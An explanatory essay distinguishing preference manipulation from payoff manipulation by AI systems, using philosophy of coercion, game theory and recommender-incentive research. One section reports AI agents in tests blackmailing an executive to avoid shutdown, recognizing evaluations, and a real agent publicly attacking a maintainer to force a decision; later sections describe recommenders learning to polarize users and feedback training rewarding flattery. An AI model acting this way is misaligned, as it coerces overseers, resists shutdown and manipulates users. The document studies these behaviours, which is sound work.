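# Preference manipulation and payoff manipulation as distinct harms from AI systems

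## What it means to change a person's preferences or their payoffs

Preference manipulation and payoff manipulation are two ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a chatbot or a recommender feed, can change what a person does. Preference manipulation changes what the person wants, while payoff manipulation changes what they gain or lose from each option without changing what they want. These names are descriptive labels rather than settled terms, and philosophers and economists mostly describe the distinction in other words, chiefly as manipulation versus coercion.

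The distinction between changing a person's preferences and changing their payoffs raises three questions. How can an AI system do either? Is changing what a person wants a different kind of harm from changing their payoffs, or the same harm caused in another way? And should the people who test AI systems for safety define and measure the shaping of preferences as a separate category? Much of the evidence comes from systems used to persuade people and from companion AI, meaning conversational systems that people design or use for an ongoing personal relationship.

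### The parts of a choice

A person deciding how to spend an evening has several options and beliefs about what each would bring. Each option has payoffs, the rewards and drawbacks that follow from choosing it. She also has preferences, meaning how she ranks or values outcomes, as distinct from what she believes about them. The model assumes that she works out what each option is worth to her, weighting uncertain outcomes by how likely she thinks they are, and chooses the best. Real people don't always decide this way, but the model's only purpose here is to separate the parts of a decision that an outsider can influence.

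Ana values an evening with friends at 6 and an evening with a chatbot at 4, so she goes out. Now suppose that skipping a night with the chatbot would end a long streak of daily conversations, which she values at 3. Going out is then worth 6 − 3 = 3, so she stays in, even though her feelings about her friends haven't changed.

If the cost is removed again and months of use change her values to 3 for friends and 5 for the chatbot, she stays in. She also stays in if her values and costs are as they were at the start but she reads in the chat that her friends are bored with her. This is false, but she believes it and so expects only 3 from going out.

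| What changed | Going out | Staying in | Ana's choice | What would get her out again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | Goes out | – |
| Payoffs | 6 − 3 = 3 | 4 | Stays in | Cutting the cost of leaving below 2 |
| Preferences | 3 | 5 | Stays in | A further change in her values, or a reward worth more than 2 for going |
| Beliefs | Expects 3, would get 6 | 4 | Stays in | The truth about her friends |

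The lie doesn't have to convince her completely, and a strong hint would be enough. Suppose an evening with her friends is worth 3 to her if they are bored and 6 if they are willing, and let *p* be the probability she gives to their being bored. Going out is then worth 6 − 3*p*, which is less than 4 once *p* is above two thirds.

*Paying and Persuading* (Luo, 2025) models a principal who can both pay an agent and control what the agent knows. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected value of *u*(*a*, *θ*) + *t*, where *θ* is the unknown state of the world, *u* is what the agent gets from the action in that state, and *t* is a payment attached to the action. The principal can influence this choice by changing *t* or by providing information that changes how likely the agent thinks each state is. For Ana, *θ* is whether her friends are bored, and the lapsed streak is a *t* of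 −3. (Luo allows only payments, but the arithmetic is the same for penalties.) The paper's example is Uber, which varies both what drivers earn and how much they can see about a trip before they accept it.

Preference manipulation is a change in *u*, which the principal in this model cannot make. Some economists do allow for it. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, separates models in which persuasion works through information from models in which it works through preferences.

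"Preference" can mean a person's ranking of actions or the values that produce that ranking, and preference manipulation concerns the values. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) uses the first sense when it describes incentives, such as contingent payments or the threat of violence, as changing a person's "induced" preferences over actions. In that sense, Ana's preference for going out reverses in every row of the table except the top one, though her values for the evenings themselves change in only one row.

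Preference manipulation is illegitimately changing what a person wants so that they choose differently. Payoff manipulation is illegitimately changing the drawbacks or rewards of a person's options, by threat, inducement, penalty or added difficulty, without changing their preferences. Belief manipulation is changing what a person takes to be true, by deception or selective information, so that they choose differently. Removing an option is not defined separately because it works like adding a drawback too great for anyone to accept.

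None of these definitions requires intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on systems that come to change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences without the designers intending it, for instance because doing so raised the system's reward during training. A useful neutral term for such cases is preference shaping, which covers any influence a system has on what people want, whether or not it is intended or harmful.

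### The same behaviour from different causes

A log of Ana's evenings shows only that she stayed in. Economists call preferences inferred from people's choices "revealed preferences", and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that commercial recommender systems rely on the same inference. Applying it to Ana always leads to the conclusion that she prefers the chatbot. She does prefer it after the months of use, but not when she stays in to protect a streak or because she believes a lie. The paper also cites Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that observation alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rational the person is, so some normative assumption is also needed.

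Preferences can also change without changing behaviour. If Ana's values had shifted only to 5 for friends and 4.5 for the chatbot, she would still go out and the log would show no change. For this reason, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects to rules based on behaviour alone.

Beliefs and preferences are easier to distinguish in theory than in practice. Franklin and colleagues distinguish cognitive states, which tell a person what the world is like, from conative states, which tell them what it ought to be like. After months with the app, Ana may have stopped caring about her friends' company, or she may have come to believe, wrongly, that their company is dull. Telling her the truth and seeing whether she goes out could show which it is, but only if somebody knows the truth and she accepts it. Carroll and colleagues list the boundary among the unsolved problems in defining manipulation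 by AI, and add that an AI system may have no internal boundary between a person's beliefs and their preferences.

### Raz's line between manipulation and coercion

The philosophical source of the distinction is a remark by Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Raz wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves those options intact but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

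In Ana's case, the false message perverts how she reaches her decision, and the months of use may pervert how she forms her preferences, so both may count as manipulation. The lapsed streak affects her options, so it is not manipulation, though it may be wrong in other ways. Most payoff manipulation is likewise not manipulation in Raz's sense.

It is mostly not coercion either. Coercion means getting someone to act by removing their acceptable alternatives, typically through a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out Robert Nozick's analysis, the most influential one. Somewhat simplified, one party coerces another when they aim to stop the other from doing something, announce a credible consequence that would make doing it less attractive than not doing it, and succeed at least partly for that reason. A warning about the streak could meet all of these conditions.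 Under Alan Wertheimer's stricter later account, the proposal must also threaten to leave the person worse off than they ought to be and leave them no reasonable choice but to give in. Ana has a reasonable choice, because she can lose the streak and still have an evening worth 3, against 4 at home. A penalty of this size is too mild to be coercion on Wertheimer's test and the wrong type to be manipulation on Raz's, though writers who define manipulation partly as pressure would count it.

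Later work on technology stays close to Raz's account. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) say that coercion constrains a person's options until only one rational course is left, while manipulation is hidden influence on how the person decides. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Someone who wants their partner to clean the house could lie that the partner's mother is coming to visit, and the partner would then decide rationally, but on a false belief. Covertly playing on the partner's desires or guilt could get the same result without a false belief. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use nearly the same scheme to test a language model. They define coercion as a forced restriction of the space in which someone decides, distinguish it from manipulation,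 and count deception as manipulation by false belief.

The wider use also has precedent. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, retells a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later, the police bring him back and recommend admission. Smith has made the police think he is a suicide risk, but he hasn't changed the admitting officer's view of the merits of his request. He has instead made refusing no longer viable.

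Noggle calls the treatment of the police psychological manipulation and the treatment of the officer situational manipulation. He distinguishes situational tactics that give the target good reason to choose differently, as Smith's did, from those that get the result without changing anybody's decision, such as redrawing electoral districts. Payoff manipulation corresponds to what Smith did to the officer. Noggle leaves open whether psychological and situational manipulation are one phenomenon or two that share a word, and the terms "preference manipulation" and "payoff manipulation" likewise shouldn't be taken to settle that question.

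### Honest advice, teaching and ordinary prices

Ana's calculations don't show that anyone has wronged her, because she could also stay home each time for innocent reasons. A friend might call to say, truthfully, that the others are worn out and will be poor company, so she expects 3 from going. The taxi into town might cost her an amount she values at 3. Or she might take up the piano with a good teacher and, after some months, value an evening at the keyboard at more than 6.

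Innocent influence on beliefs is fairly easy to identify. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as having transparent goals, offering relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeding only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. The friend on the telephone meets this standard. Saying only true things is not quite enough to meet it, since a speaker can choose which truths to mention and how to phrase them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who reports a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, knowing that patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear the survival rate.

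Preferences have no such test, because a want cannot be false in the way a belief can. The piano teacher has changed what Ana wants, and very likely meant to, but nobody thinks the teacher has manipulated her. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who holds that the fault lies in unawareness, because a person who does not know what process gave them a preference cannot correctly understand why they have it. On that view, learning is acceptable and induced addiction is not. Susser and colleagues similarly emphasize hidden influence.

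But hiddenness is an imperfect test of manipulation, because nagging and guilt trips are usually out in the open and most people would still call them manipulative. Bypassing reason is an imperfect test too, because a graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs works on feeling without seeming to wrong the smoker. Franklin and colleagues also give weight to meta-preferences, a person's preferences about which preferences to have. The piano pupil presumably wanted to become someone who enjoys playing. The numbers don't show whether Ana wanted to become someone who values her friends at 3, or whether she is worse off for it.

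Prices raise a different difficulty because offers and threats have the same form. "If you go out, you lose your streak" and "if you stay in, you get a bonus" both attach a consequence to a choice, and a bonus worth 3 would also keep Ana at home, by 7 to 6. Philosophers usually tell offers from threats by a baseline, the position the person would have been in without the proposal. Ana can still go out and get her 6 if she is offered the bonus, but the penalty cuts the value of going out to 3. On the standard view, only the penalty is a threat because only it worsens her position, though a minority of philosophers argue that offers can coerce too. The taxi fare is not a threat, because rides are not normally free and a driver who charges for one takes nothing from her that she already had.

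"Normal", however, can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick's example is a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick uses the baseline the slave would prefer, which is what ought to happen, so he counts the proposal as a threat. The streak is ambiguous in the same way. An app that has always wiped streaks leaves Ana no worse off than she had reason to expect. The penalty is a threat only if the app's maker owed her a streak that survives a night out, which is much less obvious than the claim that nobody should be beaten.

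## How an AI system can change the costs and rewards a person faces

An AI system can change a person's payoffs only through something it controls. A chatbot with no access to other software controls little beyond its own replies. An agent, which acts through software tools, may control an email account or a company's records. A shop's pricing system controls the price each customer sees. Such control lets a system threaten or reward people, make leaving expensive, make an option tedious, or charge one person more than another.

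### Threats, inducements and penalties for leaving

A threat requires control over a consequence that the person dislikes. The person also has to hear the threat and believe it, which makes threats the most visible way of changing somebody's payoffs. In Joel Feinberg's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the threatener takes control of the "option-switches". A robber, for example, removes his victim's option of keeping both her money and her life. If he runs away before she hands anything over, she has that option again and wants exactly what she wanted before. Blackmail is harder to undo, because a blackmailer who drops the demand still has the secret.

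The consequence a person wants to avoid can be emotional. Emotional blackmail, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the tactics people call manipulation, means threatening to sulk or withdraw friendship if the other person doesn't comply. A chatbot could do this through its replies alone. This is still payoff manipulation, because it attaches an unwelcome consequence to refusing and relies on the person already caring about the friendship.

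To offer an inducement, an AI system must control something the person wants, such as credits, discounts or access to a better service. The person must notice the reward for it to attract her. When the reward stops, she goes back to her earlier choice if her preferences have stayed the same, though payments and fines sometimes change motives too.

An inducement is less obviously illegitimate, but it may be so if whoever offers it has also blocked better options. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagines a destitute person on an island who is offered work for a pittance. The wage improves on destitution, but if the employer has also been stopping anyone from building boats, Zimmerman counts the offer as coercive, because the worker could otherwise have left for something better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion lies in blocking the boats rather than in offering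 the wage. A software company would be in the employer's position if it stopped customers from moving their records to a rival and then offered them a discount to stay. Those customers would need the block removed, since withdrawing the discount would only make them worse off.

Feinberg applies the term "coercion" more broadly than Zimmerman. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells Feinberg's case of a millionaire who offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the child's mother has sex with him. Feinberg calls this coercion even though the millionaire did nothing to cause her situation, while Zimmerman would call it exploitation.

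A penalty for leaving makes a person lose something they have built up, such as saved work, a purchase history or Ana's streak. Ana may see no penalty when she joins because she has nothing to lose yet, but it grows with use. Companion apps can penalize leaving in this way. If the operator removes the penalty, the people who stayed only because of it will leave, so the number of departures is a rough estimate of how many people it kept from leaving.

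### Sludge and individual prices

"Sludge" is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for deliberately making an action more difficult than necessary so that fewer people choose it. For example, a subscription might take one click to start and a long telephone call to end. The customer sees each step but can't easily tell a deliberately slow procedure from a badly designed one. An AI agent that handled cancellations could add sludge by asking again for a reason or proposing another plan, and could do so more often with customers who seemed likely to give up. Once the extra steps are removed, anyone who still wants to cancel will do so, but they won't get back the money they paid in the meantime.

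The added difficulty can also be emotional. Kiener reports a case in which researchers in El Paso put mirrors inside shopping carts to make shoppers more conscious of their weight while buying food. The products and prices stayed the same, but Kiener argues that the mirrors could shame obese shoppers enough to become coercive.

Setting individual prices requires control over the price and some information about the buyer. Suppose Ana takes a ride into town on her evenings out. Going out is worth 6 to her before the fare, which costs her the equivalent of 1, so she gets 6 − 1 = 5 from going out and 4 from staying at home. A ride app that could work out how much she values each option, perhaps from her messages, could raise her fare to 1.9. She would still go, because 4.1 is more than 4, but the app would now take nearly all the benefit she used to get from going out rather than staying at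 home. A log of her evenings would look the same. If the fare went back to 1, she would be better off by 0.9 each time.

Ana can see the fare an app charges her and decide whether the evening is worth the fare, but she can't see what the app charges her neighbour for the same journey. Companies can adjust pay in a similar way, as Uber does with its drivers.

### When two baselines disagree

Ana's higher fare shows why it can be hard to tell a threat from an offer. Under the test in Nozick's "Coercion" (1969), the distinction depends on whether "normal" means what usually happens (Kiener's "statistical baseline") or what ought to happen (his "moral baseline").

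Ana's usual fare is 1. The new proposal, "pay 1.9 or find another way into town", is a threat by the statistical baseline because it makes her worse off than usual. It is an offer by the moral baseline because nobody owes her a ride at the old fare, so she is no worse off than she is entitled to be.

Nozick's rule is to use the baseline that the recipient prefers. This gives a sensible answer in the slave case, but Ana prefers the old fare, so under the same rule a price rise counts as a threat. Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline on these grounds. In a 2026 ethics handout's version of his objection, a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is making them a less attractive offer, not threatening them.

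Giving more weight to preferences makes the problem worse. Michael Gorr argued that if the recipient's preferences decide the hard cases, they should decide all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so on his view a utility company would be coercing customers if it cut them off for not paying.

Alan Wertheimer's moral baseline avoids this result. If the app had promised to charge everyone the same fare, it would owe Ana the lower one, and charging her the higher one would then leave her worse off than she ought to be. It still wouldn't coerce her on Wertheimer's account, since she could reasonably refuse and stay at home.

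Blackmail is a difficult case for the moral baseline. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report another person's crimes to the police unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, and the criminal has no right to the blackmailer's silence, so carrying out the threat would leave the criminal no worse off than they are entitled to be. Some philosophers therefore also count a proposal as illegitimate if it ties a permissible act to an unrelated demand.

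In automated pricing, the statistical baseline is also weak because the seller controls it. If an app raises fares slightly each week, each new fare becomes the expected one, and if the app changes fares hourly, there is no expected fare to compare with.

### Extracting a fee by threatening to pay someone

*Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) shows how an outsider can extract a fee from someone by threatening to give them money.

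The paper's example is a game between the producer of an unhealthy good and its buyer. Each chooses a low or high quantity. The producer's payoff comes first in each cell of the payoff table.

| Before the outsider arrives | Buyer: low | Buyer: high |
|---|---|---|
| Producer: low | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| Producer: high | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

High production is better for the producer whatever the buyer does, because the producer receives 5 instead of 4, or 10 instead of 9. The buyer can work this out and chooses high consumption, which gives the buyer 10 instead of 6. Both receive 10, and neither could do better by switching alone, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

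The outsider now tells the producer, "Pay me 3, or I will pay you 2 whenever you choose low production." If the producer refuses, the bonus adds 2 to the producer's payoffs in the top row.

| After the producer refuses | Buyer: low | Buyer: high |
|---|---|---|
| Producer: low | 6, 14 | 11, 13 |
| Producer: high | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Low production is now better for the producer whatever the buyer does. The buyer therefore switches to low consumption, which gives the buyer 14 instead of 13, and the producer ends up with 6. If the producer pays the fee instead, its payoff falls by 3 in every cell. This doesn't change either player's best choice, so the producer gets 10 − 3 = 7. Since 7 is more than 6, a rational producer pays, and the outsider collects 3 without having to pay the bonus.

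The bonus hurts the producer only by changing what the buyer does. With these payoffs, the trick works if the bonus is more than 1, which is enough to change the producer's choice, and the fee and bonus total less than 6. With a bonus of 1.1, the fee could be 4.8, nearly half of what the producer earns.

The offer also has to be binding. Once the producer has refused, paying the bonus costs the outsider 2 and brings in nothing, so the producer would ignore the threat if the outsider could back out. The outsider could make the offer binding by depositing the money with a notary or using a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically.

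The buyer has to know about the bonus too. If only the producer knew about it, the buyer would still choose high consumption. The producer could then switch to low production and collect 9 + 2 = 11, more than the original 10. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends a formal model of strategic choice to cover changes that some players can see before they choose and others cannot.

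Even when everyone knows, the producer can defend itself by refusing the outsider and promising the buyer 2 for choosing high consumption. The buyer then gets 15 from high consumption, compared with 14 from low consumption. The producer gets 11 − 2 = 9, and the outsider loses 2.

Ramírez and colleagues also simulated players who learn by repetition, becoming more likely to choose whatever has paid well. These players refused to pay the fee and chose low production, which left the producer with 6 instead of 7 and cost the outsider 2. Refusing and then producing little earns the producer 8.5 on average across the buyer's possible strategies, while paying the fee and producing a lot earns 4.5, so a learner that starts without assumptions about the buyer drifts towards refusal. An extortionist would therefore need to know how its target makes decisions. The simulations used simple learning rules,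 so they don't show how people or language models would respond.

The payoffs alone don't distinguish extortion from a legitimate policy. In the paper's other reading of the same game, a government offers a car maker a choice between paying a tax and receiving a subsidy to make fewer petrol cars.

### Blackmail by AI agents, in tests and outside them

The best-known evidence that AI systems will threaten people comes from "Agentic Misalignment", a set of simulations published in 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the blackmail scenario, an agent with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's later account of how it changed its training.

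The executive and his company were fictional, and the scenario gave the model both a motive for blackmail and a secret to use. *From 8B to Frontier* (2026), a follow-up study on the forum LessWrong, tested how much this combination matters. When models faced the threat of shutdown but no conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans, smaller models blackmailed the executive in at most 1% of runs, while DeepSeek Chat did so in 24%.

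Blackmail rates among newer models vary widely by developer. The study covered 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs per condition, and used another model to classify the responses. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed the executive in 0–1% of runs, even when told that all strategies were acceptable. The rate was 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 99% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Instructions not to jeopardize human safety reduced V4 Pro's rate only to 64%, but reduced the older GPT-4.1's from 91% to 9%.

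Anthropic likewise reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. A low score is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model was trained on scenarios similar to the test. Across three related tests, training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasoning behind the good behaviour reduced it to 3%. Anthropic achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI system, faced the dilemma. This is better evidence of a general change because the training looked so different from the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on imitation tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

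A score of zero may also mean that the model recognized the test. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic did not give full results for these scenarios in its report on Haiku 4.5. The model's output often stated that it was being tested, and the company did not trust its behaviour to carry over to real situations. In *From 8B to Frontier*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in all 100 of its runs. The low rates are good evidence of how these models behave in a scenario they recognize as a test, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave in a real office.

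At least one comparable event has happened outside a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent, known as MJ Rathbun, that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published an article attacking him personally to pressure him into reversing the decision. Unlike in the blackmail scenario, the agent imposed the cost first, and it did so on a real person. Under Nozick's conditions, this would be coercion only if the maintainer gave in partly because the article conveyed that worse would follow, or that the agent would take it down if he reversed the decision.

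### What the person loses and what they can see

Payoff manipulation leaves a person with fewer acceptable options, but her preferences stay the same, so she can measure the loss by her own values. The streak penalty lowers the value of Ana's best available evening from 6 to 4, a loss of 2. The higher fare leaves her worse off by 0.9, and the fee in the game leaves the producer worse off by 3. The bonus for staying at home, by contrast, would leave Ana better off by 1.

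The size of a loss depends on the baseline it is compared with. It also can't show that anybody did wrong, since an honest price rise causes a loss too. And the same loss can matter in one context and not in another. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to break a person's window unless that person kills somebody. The threat may wrongfully interfere with the person, but the threatened loss is far too small to excuse the killing.

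The victim of a threat usually knows she has something to complain about, and can refuse, report it or look for a counter-offer as the producer did. Payoff manipulation can change a person's choice only if she knows something about the cost before she decides. But she may not know who imposed it or why. In one of the simulated blackmail runs, the model Gemma 3 12B impersonated another employee and hinted at the affair without making an explicit threat. The executive would have felt the pressure without knowing that it came from the AI system he was about to shut down.

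When prices are set individually, people don't know what others pay. Ana knows that her fare is 1.9 and can correctly judge that the evening is still worth it, but she can't tell from this that the app set the fare to take nearly all her gain. To find out, she would have to compare the fare on her phone with the one on her neighbour's.

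## How an AI system can change what a person wants

An AI system can change what Ana wants only indirectly, whereas a ride app can raise her fare just by changing a number. The system can change what she sees, what she does and what she gets for doing it, and her wants may then change in response. In the earlier example, months of use lowered the value she put on an evening with friends from 6 to 3. A system can learn to cause shifts like this even if nobody planned them.

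### How experience changes preferences

People usually explain what someone does by what she wants. In the framework that Franklin and colleagues propose, behaviour also influences preferences, and often comes before them. Ana might open the chatbot one night because she is tired, and come to like it because she keeps using it.

The framework includes two other influences on preference, choice architecture and capability. Choice architecture is the environment in which people act, including what is easy to reach and what other people seem to be doing. Capability matters because people on average prefer activities they find easy. Someone who chats with a companion app every night becomes fluent at it and may lose some ease at talking with people over dinner, so their attachment to the app could grow.

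Franklin and colleagues argue that behaviour can also change what people prefer. If so, a nudge that changes behaviour may change preferences too. This weakens the defence, often made by people who design nudges, that they only influence behaviour and leave every option open.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the psychological evidence that actions change preferences. After choosing between two things, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as is probably the case for most choices between one short video and the next. Over longer periods, people who have invested in a course of action tend to persist with it, even when stopping would be better.

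Rewards and habits can change what a person wants without any deliberate choice. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces liking or disliking. This includes habits, emotional reactions and automatic responses to reinforcement. By this definition, an app that follows each visit with something pleasant can create a preference that its user has never thought about.

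The evidence on repeated exposure is less direct. Kanwal and Tran argue that digital platforms spread preferences less by persuading people than by controlling what they keep seeing. They cite research linking television, the internet and smartphones to differences in attention and sensitivity to reward. They claim only that these differences could plausibly alter what people want over time.

How much a change in preferences matters depends on which preferences change. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. An hour of videos can easily change which video someone wants next. The claim that a feed can change how much she values friendship goes much further, and clicks alone would be poor evidence for it.

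### How a reward for clicks can favour changing tastes

Suppose a feed recommends posts to one person for ten rounds. Varied content gets 0.5 expected clicks a round, or 5.0 in total. Narrow content, all on one subject, gets only 0.4 a round at first because she prefers variety. After three rounds of it her tastes shift, and it then gets 0.8 a round for the remaining seven. Its total is 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.8 expected clicks.

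A system that looks one round ahead picks varied content, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. Her tastes then never shift, so the system makes the same choice every round. A system that maximizes total clicks over all ten rounds picks narrow content. Both plans yield 2.0 clicks after four rounds, so any system that plans for five or more rounds gets more clicks by changing her tastes.

The designers may never have thought about her tastes, and the software may contain no variable for them. Many recommenders are trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned it reward. If a run of narrow posts leads to more clicks, the system will learn to show such runs, as it would any other sequence that gets more clicks.

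A causal influence diagram makes this kind of problem visible before anyone trains the system. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it as a graph without loops in which arrows show what affects what. It has decision nodes for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what it aims to maximize, and structure nodes for everything else. In their example of a content recommender, the decision is which posts to show, the utility is the number of clicks, and a structure node represents the user's opinions. Posts affect clicks along two paths:

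- posts → clicks
- posts → opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to use only the direct path, by finding posts that suit the user as she is. But it can also raise the total by changing her opinions.

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision can change its utility through that variable. The term describes the task and doesn't imply that the software has desires or plans. The test for the incentive keeps the system's best decision but gives the variable the value it would have had under a different decision. The incentive is present if the expected utility changes. In the ten-round example, the best plan is narrow content. With the tastes she would have had under varied content, that plan would earn only 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 clicks instead of 6.8. The other 2.8 clicks come from changing her tastes, so the system has an instrumental control incentive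 on her tastes.

This incentive can exist only if the diagram has a path from the decision through the variable to the utility. If there is such a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply this analysis to designs from the research literature on news and social media feeds. A feed typically records clicks and likes, which don't fully reveal why a person clicked. Two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The feed records the same clicks for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A realistic diagram therefore needs a node for the person's interests, which the feed cannot observe. It also needs an arrow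 from recommendations to those interests, because reading can change people's interests.

The resulting path runs from a recommendation to the user's later interests, then to her recorded clicks, and finally to the system's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this path "user tampering". By their definition, a system tampers with users if it sometimes makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make if its recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Designers can't simply cut the path by hiding past clicks from the system, because it needs them to learn which recommendations work.

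### A simulated feed that learned to polarize

To see whether a standard algorithm would find this path, Kasirzadeh and Evans trained one on five simulated users. It used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much future reward each action leads to. In each run, it recommended thirty posts to one user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The researchers also programmed the users to polarize, so that posts from the opposing side made them more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a maximum probability of 75%. This rule simplifies findings from research on social media.

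The algorithm spent most of the first quarter of the run learning left-wing users' tastes from left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. It then showed them mainly left-wing posts for the rest of the run. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whom the algorithm could not polarize, got posts that matched his original tastes.

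The second quarter can increase total clicks even though it reduces them at first. For the strongly left-wing user, showing eight right-wing posts in place of left-wing ones loses about 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks. If the right-wing posts raised her click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to the full 75%, the last fifteen posts would get 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 more expected clicks.

This result shows that an ordinary algorithm, guided only by clicks, can find and exploit a feed's polarizing effect on users. It is not evidence that real feeds polarize people, because the researchers built that effect into their simulated users. The algorithm followed the same strategy with users who were not part of its training, and it converged on that strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

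The strategy got only about as many clicks as a simpler recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans tested, which picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever had done best. The simpler recommender would also have polarized users a little by accident, since about a third of the random posts it showed a left-wing or right-wing user came from the opposing side.

A system's horizon is the number of rounds over which it adds up reward. Shortening the horizon helps in the ten-round example, where a system that plans for four rounds or fewer gains nothing by shifting tastes. But short horizons can also cause harmful influence. Clickbait raises clicks now and erodes trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that this was one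 of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence users.

### Which of a person's preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues therefore ask what a system should maximize if it can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In this model, a system in state *s* takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and the system receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). The reward function *R* does not change.

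Their extension, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a variable *θ* for the person's cognitive state. The action now affects both the next state of the world and the next *θ*. The reward becomes *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*), so the same event can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. Since *θ* includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, the model doesn't separate preference manipulation from belief manipulation.

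Adding up the reward over several rounds requires choosing which *θ* to use for each round. Three natural choices are the person's initial preferences, her current preferences in each round, and her final preferences. These give different totals in the ten-round example, where clicks stand in for what she values.

| Preferences used to score all ten rounds | Varied content | Narrow content | Better plan |
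|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 5.0 | 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 | Varied |
| Current in each round | 5.0 | 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.8 | Narrow |
| Final | 5.0 | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 | Narrow |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning in effect score each recommendation by the user's preferences at that moment, because those preferences determine what she clicks. This rewards the system for making her easier to please. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first exposure is worth −100 to him but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth 100, so the system's total reward is positive from the third exposure on.

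Scoring by final preferences is worse in this respect, because the original Bob's objection no longer counts. The converted Bob approves even of the first exposure, so manipulating him raises the system's score within a single round. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate a response after reading it. Anything in the response that wins them over, including flattery, can raise the rating.

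A system that serves people's initial preferences can still stop them from changing their minds, though it looks safer. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and steer him back if he loses interest. Such a system can even earn reward for changing the initial preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

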